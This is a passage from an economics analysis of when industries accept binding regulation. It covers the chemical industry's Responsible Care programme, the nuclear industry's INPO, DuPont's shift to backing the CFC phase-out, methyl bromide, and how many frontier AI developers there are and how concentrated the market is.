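The 69 percent figure implies that member plants, had they not joined, would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members did. Some difference is plausible, since larger firms and firms with more toxic emissions were more likely to join. But the third row can't be right as it stands, because the accidents in the second column are a subset of all accidents and so can't be more common. The estimates are also significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members with similar non-members,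 they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate of 2.99.

The correction relies on hazardous air pollutants, which companies had to reduce by law. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reasoned that joining would be cheaper for a company whose emissions contained a larger share of these pollutants, because it had to clean up anyway. Such companies were more likely to be members in their data, but less likely in data for later years, according to an appendix to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*. The relationship may have changed over time, but a correction that depends on it deserves some caution.

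Even so, a code might reduce accidents without reducing pollution, because preventing accidents often saves a company money. An accident can injure workers, stop production and raise insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that much of the work of prevention requires management attention more than expensive equipment, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting routine pollution often means redesigning a process or installing new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A voluntary code may therefore work best for precautions that companies would have found worthwhile without it but had neglected.

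### What changed when outsiders checked?

In 2002, after years of criticism, the association approved a requirement for independent auditors to certify every member under Responsible Care. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007. The number of competitors did not change by a comparable amount, so the new requirement provides a useful test of outside inspection.

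Li and colleagues compared how accident rates changed at member and non-member plants before and after 2005. Their 2014 version covered 1,460 plants and found no significant effect of certification. The published study, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, reached the same conclusion with 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. But serious accidents are rare, and the 2014 version included only 150 in sixteen years, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

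The same version also found no significant difference in accidents between members and similar non-members from 1995 to 2010. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. The programme may have helped at first and other firms may then have caught up, which would have left little for certification to improve.

There was more room for improvement in pollution, but no clear effect there either. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants over the same years. In an earlier version, they had found that certification reduced emissions, but in the published version they found no discernible effect on average.

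Government inspectors may have done better than private auditors. In the 2014 accident study, plants had fewer accidents after more OSHA inspections or larger fines. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that enforcement works, because accidents themselves lead to inspections and fines. Serious accidents are so rare that a plant that has just had one is likely to have fewer afterwards, even if enforcement has no effect.

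### Did the industry accept a mandate?

Adopting a code does not count as accepting a mandate, and one purpose of Responsible Care was to avoid stricter laws. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), which focused on the Australian version, described the program partly as an attempt to "take the heat out of demands for stricter government regulation". The Canadian association also hoped to forestall regulation, and its president warned that public mistrust could expose the industry to "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions".

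The American association had similar motives. According to King and Lenox, its predecessor was founded in 1872 to protect members from harmful regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who concluded from the association's formerly confidential documents that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

If the aim was to prevent new federal laws altogether, the programme failed. Congress passed the right-to-know law on toxic releases in 1986, three years before the association ratified the code, and added accident-prevention requirements to the Clean Air Act in 1990. OSHA followed in 1992 with a rule on managing dangerous chemical processes. According to Li and colleagues, the association recognised by 2002 that government regulation had caught up with the code's requirements. The programme could still have made some of these rules milder or prevented others,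 but that is much harder to observe.

It is also less clear what the industry wanted from the 1986 and 1990 laws. Research on Responsible Care has focused on share prices, pollution and accidents, which cannot show whether the association's lobbyists opposed these laws outright or negotiated over particular clauses. Individual members could also take their own positions, as DuPont did on CFCs. Bhopal is therefore good evidence that damage to a shared reputation can push firms to regulate themselves, but weak evidence that it makes them welcome a mandate.

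### Why did nuclear operators do better?

American nuclear operators had faced a similar problem five years before Bhopal. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the share prices of electric utilities fell across the country. Afterward, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at one another's plants. Its founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

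Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing accident risk. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave its assessment of a member to the commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown.

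The Canadian version of Responsible Care falls somewhere between the two. The Canadian association had about 70 member companies, with more than 90 percent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity. Some had at first refused to sign its statement of principles because their lawyers feared a judge might use it against them after an accident. After Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership. It introduced outside verification in 1994 and once asked a company to leave for neglecting public outreach.

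| | Responsible Care, US, before 2005 | Responsible Care, Canada | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180, with over half of output | About 70, with over 90% of capacity | Fewer than Responsible Care in the US |
| Outside checks | None required | From 1994 | The nuclear regulator |
| Strongest sanction used | Pressure from other members | Asking a member to leave | Report to the regulator, leading to a shutdown |

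Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999, according to Moffet and colleagues. This looks much better than the American results, but there is no comparison with similar non-members. Moffet and colleagues say that compulsory reporting, legal limits on some substances and a separate government programme also contributed to the cuts. They still credit Responsible Care with getting all members to act, rather than only a few leaders.

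These comparisons cannot separate the effect of small numbers from that of outside enforcement, because the two smaller groups also had stronger checks. I think enforcement better explains INPO's success, mainly because a nuclear operator that ignored INPO risked losing the use of its reactor, a far more serious sanction than the embarrassment at a meeting that a chemical company risked by ignoring Responsible Care. Certification's disappointing results in the US fit this explanation, since an auditor who can only withhold a certificate is much less threatening than a regulator who can close a plant.

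INPO's smaller membership probably helped too, because each member was easier to watch. But the limited competition among utilities may have mattered more than their number. At the time, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved. A utility that spent more on safety than the others did not lose customers to them, so acting alone cost it little more than acting with them. Chemical companies that did the same could lose sales to cheaper rivals, including the many firms outside the association.

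## Why did CFC producers come to back a binding ban?

Research on Responsible Care doesn't settle whether chemical companies would have welcomed a safety law. CFC producers are a better test case because they fought binding limits on their product for over a decade and then supported a treaty that imposed them.

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of synthetic chemicals, in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays, and used them to make plastic foam and clean electronic circuit boards. CFCs are cheap, do not burn and are not very toxic. They last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields people, crops and sea life from most of that light. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up. The chemists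 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this theory in 1974.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Five companies made CFCs in the United States in 1986, and a few others imported them. The government later based quotas on that year, and DuPont's share was 46 percent, Allied-Signal's 24 percent and Pennwalt's 13 percent, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988). The effective number of competitors was 3.4.

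The industry also included minor producers. Seidel, Ye and Andersen report in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* that 22 countries had CFC plants in 1986, although plants in developed countries made about 95 percent of all CFCs.

### From opposition to a phase-out

DuPont and other chemical companies paid for research to test the 1974 theory. DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. But *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, quotes a 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

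In 1975, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States then banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments had rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban.

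In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the proposal. The Reagan administration had little interest in it, and new scientific reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone to 2 to 4 percent. DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

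DuPont changed its position in a September 1986 statement, which concluded that it "would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and supported a binding agreement under the Vienna Convention, a 1985 treaty on the ozone layer that had set no limits. DuPont was asking governments to restrain growth but did not yet accept that production had to fall.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, froze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and required cuts of 20 percent in 1993 and another 30 percent in 1998. DuPont supported the treaty while saying publicly that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. When American senators asked the company in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, it replied that the evidence did not warrant dramatic cuts. A month later, it announced that it would phase out production entirely.

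The market was about equally concentrated throughout. DuPont had more than half of American capacity when it opposed regulation, and 46 percent of the American quota, based on 1986 figures, when it supported the treaty. Capacity and quota are slightly different measures, but these figures show no sign of increasing concentration. The owners of the three smallest American producers had sold them by 1989, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010), but the industry had already changed its position by then. The small number of producers therefore cannot be the whole cause of the change, although it may have made the change easier.

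The producers disagreed about a limit even though there were few of them. Much of American industry moved together, because DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its change of policy before revealing that it also supported a limit. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and at first accepted only a limit that left room for growth. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

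### What was different in 1986?

DuPont faced proposed bans in both 1980 and 1986, but fought only the first. Comparing the two years helps separate causes that could explain its change of position from those that were present all along.

| | 1980: DuPont opposes further limits | 1986: DuPont supports a worldwide limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A few large ones | A few large ones |
| CFC profits | Low | Low |
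| Substitutes | Known, but too expensive to compete | Known, but too expensive to compete |
| World CFC production | Below its 1974 peak | Back near that peak and rising |
| Science | A forecast of 16 percent ozone loss | An ozone hole, with its cause in dispute |
| Domestic threat | EPA proposes an eventual ban | EPA officials call for an 85 percent cut |
| International agreement | No framework for a treaty | Framework in place, binding limits under discussion |

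Low profits partly explain why producers came to back a ban, but not when they did. The loss of the American aerosol market had left them with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise CFC prices faster than inflation. CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, according to Falkner, so the company had relatively little to lose by giving them up. But the business had been weak since the late 1970s, when DuPont was still resisting regulation.

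DuPont's scientists had identified several CFC substitutes by the late 1970s, but customers would not buy them while CFCs were available and cheaper. In its 1986 statement, DuPont complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the "needed incentives", and estimated that with them it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years. A company in this position cannot profit from the new product until a rule restricts the old one.

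Maxwell and Briscoe think this prospect was central to DuPont's decision. Producers expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs. The substitutes would also be harder to make, and each would require hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only the largest chemical companies were likely to compete.

Customers could pay such prices for substitutes because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. CFCs cost about $1.50 a kilogram in the 1980s, according to Seidel and colleagues. If a $500 refrigerator needed one kilogram, a substitute at ten times the price would add $13.50, or less than 3 percent, to the refrigerator's cost.

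The threat of domestic regulation had become more credible by 1986. In 1980, the companies could hope that a new administration would drop the EPA's proposal, and it did. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived public concern, and in 1986 DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs, Joe Steed, and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. By then, DuPont was therefore probably comparing the treaty with a harsher American law rather than with no regulation.

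An American law would also have repeated the problem with the aerosol ban by imposing costs on American producers while leaving European companies free to carry on as before. A treaty could come closer to imposing those costs on all producers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on American officials making sure that the treaty gave European producers no competitive advantage.

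The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Members could not import CFCs from them after one year, or products containing CFCs after about four years. A small producer in a country that stayed out therefore could not simply take over the markets DuPont gave up.

The credible threat and the possibility of a treaty best explain the timing, because both changed between 1980 and 1986. Expected profits from substitutes help explain why DuPont could accept the result. We can't determine how much each cause contributed from one company at two dates, particularly since the ozone hole affected the science and the politics at the same time.

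### Did DuPont follow the science?

DuPont says it acted when the evidence justified it. In 1986, its specific concern was growth in CFC use. World production had stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983 but was rising again, and all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions reached three to five times their level at the time. DuPont did not mention the ozone hole in its September statement, and pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone over the previous 20 years.

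This was a reasonable argument, and DuPont's scientists had made it internally. In June 1986, Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland began testing what would happen if production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both DuPont and the American government, and that this changed the choices facing other countries and companies.

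Scientific findings also prompted the March 1988 announcement. That month, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report came out, he and Steed recommended curtailing production. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

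Maxwell and Briscoe accept that the report hastened the decision but argue that DuPont had chosen its direction in 1986. The managers had little need to discuss money in 1988 if they already believed the company's future lay in substitutes. They also knew the panel's findings would probably lead to stricter rules. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs wanted the company to announce its phase-out before any rival could, to get most of the public credit.

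Falkner adds that the report did not require a particular policy. DuPont could have defended the Protocol's 50 percent cut as a sensible precaution, as most of the industries that used CFCs continued to do.

A better test is how DuPont responded when the science threatened products it still wanted to sell. Many of its early substitutes for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone. By 1988 some scientists were warning that the most common HCFC might soon become unacceptable. DuPont lobbied for HCFCs to remain available for decades, and in 1990 it told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them soon.

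DuPont made a serious argument that refrigerator makers might keep using CFCs if they feared losing the replacement too. But in 1991, when DuPont was already selling substitutes, its executives encouraged the EPA to phase out CFCs faster. The company clearly responded to evidence, though more readily when it had another product to sell.

### How a limit on output can raise profits

A production limit can also make the old product more profitable for a while. When producers have to sell less, the price rises, and newcomers can't profit from it without a share of the quota. In effect, the government enforces a limit on output that the firms could not maintain among themselves.

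In the earlier Cournot market of five firms, each produces 10 units at a cost of 40 per unit and earns a profit of 100. If the government cuts every firm's output by half, total output falls from 50 to 25 and the price rises from 50 to 75. Each firm then earns 35 on each of its 5 units, for a profit of 175.

If N firms each cut output by a fraction c, each firm's profit is multiplied by (1 − c)(1 + Nc). The table shows the change in profit for two sizes of cut.

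| Number of firms | Change in profit, output cut by 20% | Change in profit, output cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4% | −25% |
| 2 | +12% | 0 |
| 3 | +28% | +25% |
| 5 | +60% | +75% |
| 10 | +140% | +200% |

A limit on how much firms can sell is more attractive to an industry with more competitors. A monopolist has already chosen the output that suits it best, so a limit can only hurt it. Ten competing firms produce far more than would maximise their joint profit, and a limit can raise their profits by reducing that output. This applies only to limits on sales. A rule that makes every firm fit a safety device raises their costs without giving them this benefit.

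The way the United States carried out the Montreal Protocol could have produced such a gain. The EPA gave producers and importers free, tradeable permits in proportion to their 1986 business. In November 1988, the Federal Trade Commission's economists warned that this could give the companies a windfall, and recommended auctioning the permits so the public would receive their value.

The economists also described three circumstances that could shrink or eliminate the windfall: producing less might raise the average cost of each unit, companies might find no other use for their idle factories, or customters might stop buying when the price rose. They did not know whether any of these applied to CFCs. DuPont did not take the full gain at first because it held its prices down to keep customers for its substitutes.

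A windfall could even slow the search for substitutes. A company with valuable permits has less reason to invent something that makes them worthless, although it also has to worry that a competitor will. Producers had argued that they needed the extra money to develop alternatives, but the Federal Trade Commission's economists answered that investors or banks would fund a substitute if it looked profitable.

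Quota profits alone are unlikely to explain DuPont's change of position. When DuPont backed a worldwide limit in 1986, it could not have known that American permits would be free. A quota also produces no profit once it reaches zero, so quota profits can explain why the company chose a full phase-out only through the income earned before then.

### The tax that took some of it back

Congress soon took part of the gain through a tax on CFCs. The tax came from the Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989 and took effect on 1 January 1990, according to Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*. Maxwell and Briscoe place it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but the legislative history printed with *Sec. 4681* of the tax code dates the provision to 19 December 1989.

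The tax began at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, about twice what the product cost, according to ILSR, an American research organisation. By 1993 the basic rate was $3.35 a pound, which the government adjusted for how much each chemical damaged ozone. The tax also covered imported products, so foreign manufacturers could not avoid it by using CFCs abroad and selling the finished goods in America.

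A tax can take back a quota windfall without raising the price further. In the five-firm example, the price of 75 depends only on how much the quota lets the firms sell. If the government also charges 15 per unit, customers still pay 75 and each firm's profit falls from 175 to 100, which is what it earned before the quota.

The tax on CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals brought in $757 million for 1993, but that figure does not show how much profit CFC producers lost. It included tax on the other chemicals, on imports and on stocks, and customers may have paid some of the tax through higher prices.

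### What went wrong for DuPont?

Many customers did not want the substitutes that DuPont hoped to sell them. Electronics companies had said they could not easily do without CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, but within a few years they had switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, according to Falkner. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFC-113 as the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

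European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt refrigerator maker to try hydrocarbons as a coolant, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 percent of the country's household refrigerator market. Seidel and colleagues estimate that recycling, lower emissions and alternatives of a different kind have replaced up to 85 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

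The chemical companies did better with larger refrigeration systems and car air conditioners. In September 1988, DuPont announced plans to begin commercial production of HFC-134a, a chlorine-free coolant, in 1990. It hoped to get ahead of its competitors in a market that accounted for about 40 percent of American CFC use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*. A chemical industry analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* expected the commitment to a full phase-out to be good business.

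HFC-134a found a large market, but competition reduced its price. Forecasts had ranged from three to eight times the price of CFCs, whereas Seidel and colleagues put the later price at slightly more than double, after adjusting for inflation. DuPont had expected technical difficulty to limit competition, and for a time it did, but companies in China and India eventually entered the business.

Regulators also restricted some of the substitutes. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, but Congress set limits on HCFCs in 1990, and the treaty's members agreed in 1992 to phase them out. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they faced environmental objections because they are powerful greenhouse gases.

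The phase-out went so quickly that the American government asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for a year longer than it had planned. DuPont had intended to stop in 1994, when about 140 million American cars still had air conditioners that used CFCs, and carmakers feared a shortage.

These disappointments explain some of the disagreement among researchers. Falkner concludes that producers never found a win-win solution, because they had fought regulation for over ten years and then paid heavily to replace their products. Maxwell and Briscoe think large producers gained from the treaty. Gareau calls it the best outcome available to them, but also cites Parson, a historian of the treaty, who does not think DuPont necessarily agreed to it to increase its profits.

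DuPont might well have preferred that nobody had connected CFCs with ozone, but still preferred the treaty to a strict American law. Its decision in 1986 depended on what it expected to earn, so the lower prices in later years are weak evidence against a profit motive.

The German producer Hoechst shows that a company could give up CFCs without expecting much from substitutes. CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its sales, it was already moving away from cheap bulk chemicals, and it was attracting bad publicity. In April 1989 it set a 1995 deadline for ending production, five years earlier than DuPont's, and stopped in 1994.

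### Why was methyl bromide harder?

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers use to sterilise soil, mainly before planting strawberries and tomatoes. It also destroys ozone, and in the 1990s scientists considered a phase-out one of the quickest ways to help the ozone layer recover. Members of the Montreal Protocol added it to the treaty in 1992 but at first agreed only to freeze production and consumption.

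Gareau names five producers that took part in the early discussions: Great Lakes Chemical and Ethyl Corporation in the United States, Rhône-Poulenc and Atochem in France, and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. The list may be incomplete and does not give market shares, but the industry clearly had few producers. If having few producers were enough to win an industry's support for a ban, methyl bromide should have been a promising case.

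The producers resisted instead. They made no alternatives and had no plans to sell any, so they would gain nothing from a ban to make up for the lost product. When the treaty's technical committee assessed the alternatives in 1994, manufacturers and many users pressed it to conclude that there were none. France and Israel, where some of the largest producers were based, opposed international restrictions.

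American farmers also objected to a ban on methyl bromide because they feared losing sales to foreign competitors, particularly in China, which already grew strawberries with very little of the chemical. In 1991, the United States used almost 40 percent of the world's methyl bromide, and about half of that went on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. A worldwide ban would therefore cost American growers more than it cost some of their rivals. DuPont, by contrast, had supported limits on CFCs in the hope that they would cost its competitors more.

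The growers' fears may have been exaggerated. The technical committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 percent of uses, and one later study estimated that the final cost to growers would be a fraction of what the American government claimed. But economists at the University of California, Davis, funded by the California Strawberry Commission, found that a ban would hurt some growers and help competing regions.

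The treaty's rules made it easier for the growers to win exemptions than for CFC users. To keep using CFCs, a user had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government could request an exemption if a lack of the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption".

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had agreed to end most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005. When the treaty's members refused exemptions in 2003, an American delegate warned that the refusal could destroy support for the treaty in the United States. The members later allowed nearly 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005. The United States received almost half of all exemptions that year and more than 90 percent in 2009.

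### What do the two cases isolate?

CFCs and methyl bromide each had few major producers and came under the same treaty, so neither the small number of firms nor the treaty's general design can explain why the CFC industry accepted a ban and the methyl bromide industry fought one. The most obvious difference for the producers is that the large CFC companies expected to sell a replacement. Atochem, which made both chemicals, developed CFC substitutes after opposing the treaty, but the methyl bromide industry had no similar business to move into.

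This is an imperfect test because CFCs and methyl bromide differed in other ways. CFC buyers could often pass on a higher price, while strawberry growers, who used methyl bromide, competed with farms that a ban would barely affect. The ozone hole had created strong public pressure over CFCs, but methyl bromide never attracted as much. Experts also disagreed more about whether alternatives to methyl bromide worked, although some of that disagreement came from the producers.

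The comparison also doesn't show how a large number of producers would have acted, because neither industry had many. Being few in number may have helped the CFC companies once they had decided to act. Thirteen producers from around the world pooled their safety testing of substitutes in 1987 and 1988, which would probably have been harder to organise among a hundred. This cooperation was useful only because they had substitutes to test.

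The phase-out of halons, a group of firefighting chemicals, suggests that a ban can succeed without a profitable substitute. The American halon market was even more concentrated than the CFC market, with an effective number of 2.7 suppliers. Developed countries stopped producing halons before they stopped producing CFCs, and before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. Very little halon was ever used on fires, so users could cut waste and rely on their large existing stocks.

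## How many competitors are there at the AI frontier, and how unequal are they?

The number of frontier AI developers can be anywhere from three to several dozen, depending on how close a company's models must be to the strongest ones to count. The American government knew which companies made CFCs because it gave each of them a quota, but nobody keeps a comparable list of frontier developers.

### Who is close to the front?

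Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. In October, *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that combines many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, bringing Google closer to the front than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

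Another index gives a different top three. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a score of 55 on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while the OpenAI and Google models both scored 53. Moonshot therefore ranked second among developers on that index that day.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days such models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and finds the date when a public closed model first matched that score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177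 days behind.

If "near" means within six months, these figures raise the count from three to five. That count could soon fall, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until its developer releases something better. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Without a new release, Amazon would drop out of the six-month group within about a week of Raschka's calculation.

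Raschka compares only open-weight models with the closed leaders, so the count of five could miss closed developers that are slightly behind, most obviously Elon Musk's xAI. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" as the companies at the leading edge.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind on similar skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A law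 aimed at cyberattacks could therefore reasonably treat Z.ai and DeepSeek as either inside or outside a six-month limit.

Public tests may also understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka points out that counting the leaders' unreleased models could make the gap longer still.

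Broader definitions give much larger numbers. INET, an economics research institute, counted at least 14 companies making frontier models in October 2024. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts every developer of language models for cognitive tasks, and finds that the number rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from 2 to 8. This group includes makers of cheap models as well as the most capable ones, so it is a better guide to customers' choices than to which developers could cause a catastrophe.

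### Which developers would a law cover?

A legislator can't easily write "within six months of the best model" into a statute, because a company would not know from one month to the next whether the law applied to it. Existing laws use fixed thresholds instead. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

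Google, with annual revenue above $400 billion, easily exceeds California's revenue threshold, as does OpenAI, whose revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year by March 2026. Amazon exceeds it too, even if its AI models earn very little, because the threshold applies to the whole group's revenue. A start-up could train an equally capable model and avoid the heaviest duties until its revenue grew.

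Fixed computing thresholds tend to cover more companies over time. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions of AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months, so many more companies will soon be able to afford a training run that only a few can afford today. But developers also learn to get the same performance from less computing, so a company could come close to the frontier while staying below the threshold. The law would then not cover a competitor that the leaders take seriously.

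### How concentrated is the spending?

A third way to count competitors is by market share. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's report on business use of AI, estimates what companies spend on access to models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model.

| Developer | Share of business API spending, 2025 | Share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
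| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |
| Effective number of competitors | 3.4–3.6 | 2.4–2.5 |

The last row applies the earlier formula and gives a range because the remaining firms' individual shares are unknown. By this measure, the market lost about one competitor in a year, although no major developer left and Google's models were close to the best. The market is now slightly more concentrated than the American cigarette market was when Philip Morris and Reynolds disagreed over the tobacco bill.

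Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, the company with the largest share in its figures. The figures also leave out consumers, among whom OpenAI is much stronger. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

The order was almost reversed in a survey on the neighbouring market for platforms used to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that of 162 businesses that named their main platform, 33 percent named OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's. If no other platform was bigger than Anthropic's, the effective number of competitors was between 4.7 and 5.6, about twice the figure for API spending.

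Developers' reported revenues don't reliably show how unequal they are, because developers count revenue differently. Suppose two developers each make $100 in sales through cloud companies, which keep $20 of each developer's sales. If one reports the full $100 and the other reports the $80 it receives, their shares appear to be 56 and 44 percent, although their sales are equal.

Spending also understates the importance of the fringe. Open-weight models accounted for 19 percent of American companies' AI use in September 2026 but only 4 percent of their spending, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on the Menlo report. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with about $0.70 for closed models, which is enough to explain the gap between use and spending. A low price doesn't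 make a model that can help with a cyberattack any less dangerous, so use is probably the better measure of how much of the market a safety mandate would miss if it exempted open-weight models.

The fringe is also concentrated. Kimi takes 61 percent of American business spending on open-weight models, DeepSeek 15 percent, Z.ai's GLM 11 percent, Meta's Llama 7 percent and Alibaba's Qwen 3 percent. The effective number of competitors is 2.4, about the same as for API spending as a whole. Regulators would need to reach only three or four companies to cover most of the fringe, though most of these companies are in China.

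### Will the number stay small?

High fixed costs are one reason to expect concentration. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that a leading model is very expensive to train but cheap to run, so the average cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek add that data, computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and that the first company to reach a market has an advantage.

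Capital is a major barrier to entry. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. Even the most successful start-ups have relied on such firms. Aguirre (2024) mapped the industry's alliances in *On Labs and Fabs* and found that leading labs had secured computing power through partnerships with cloud companies, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Google and Amazon.

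Chinese developers have a harder time getting computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Publishing the model's weights allowed companies with spare computers to run it instead.

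In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) expects the industry to become less competitive because large technology companies control four chokepoints: computing, data, access to models and distribution to customers. For example, a cloud company that also develops models could charge a rival developer more for computing power.

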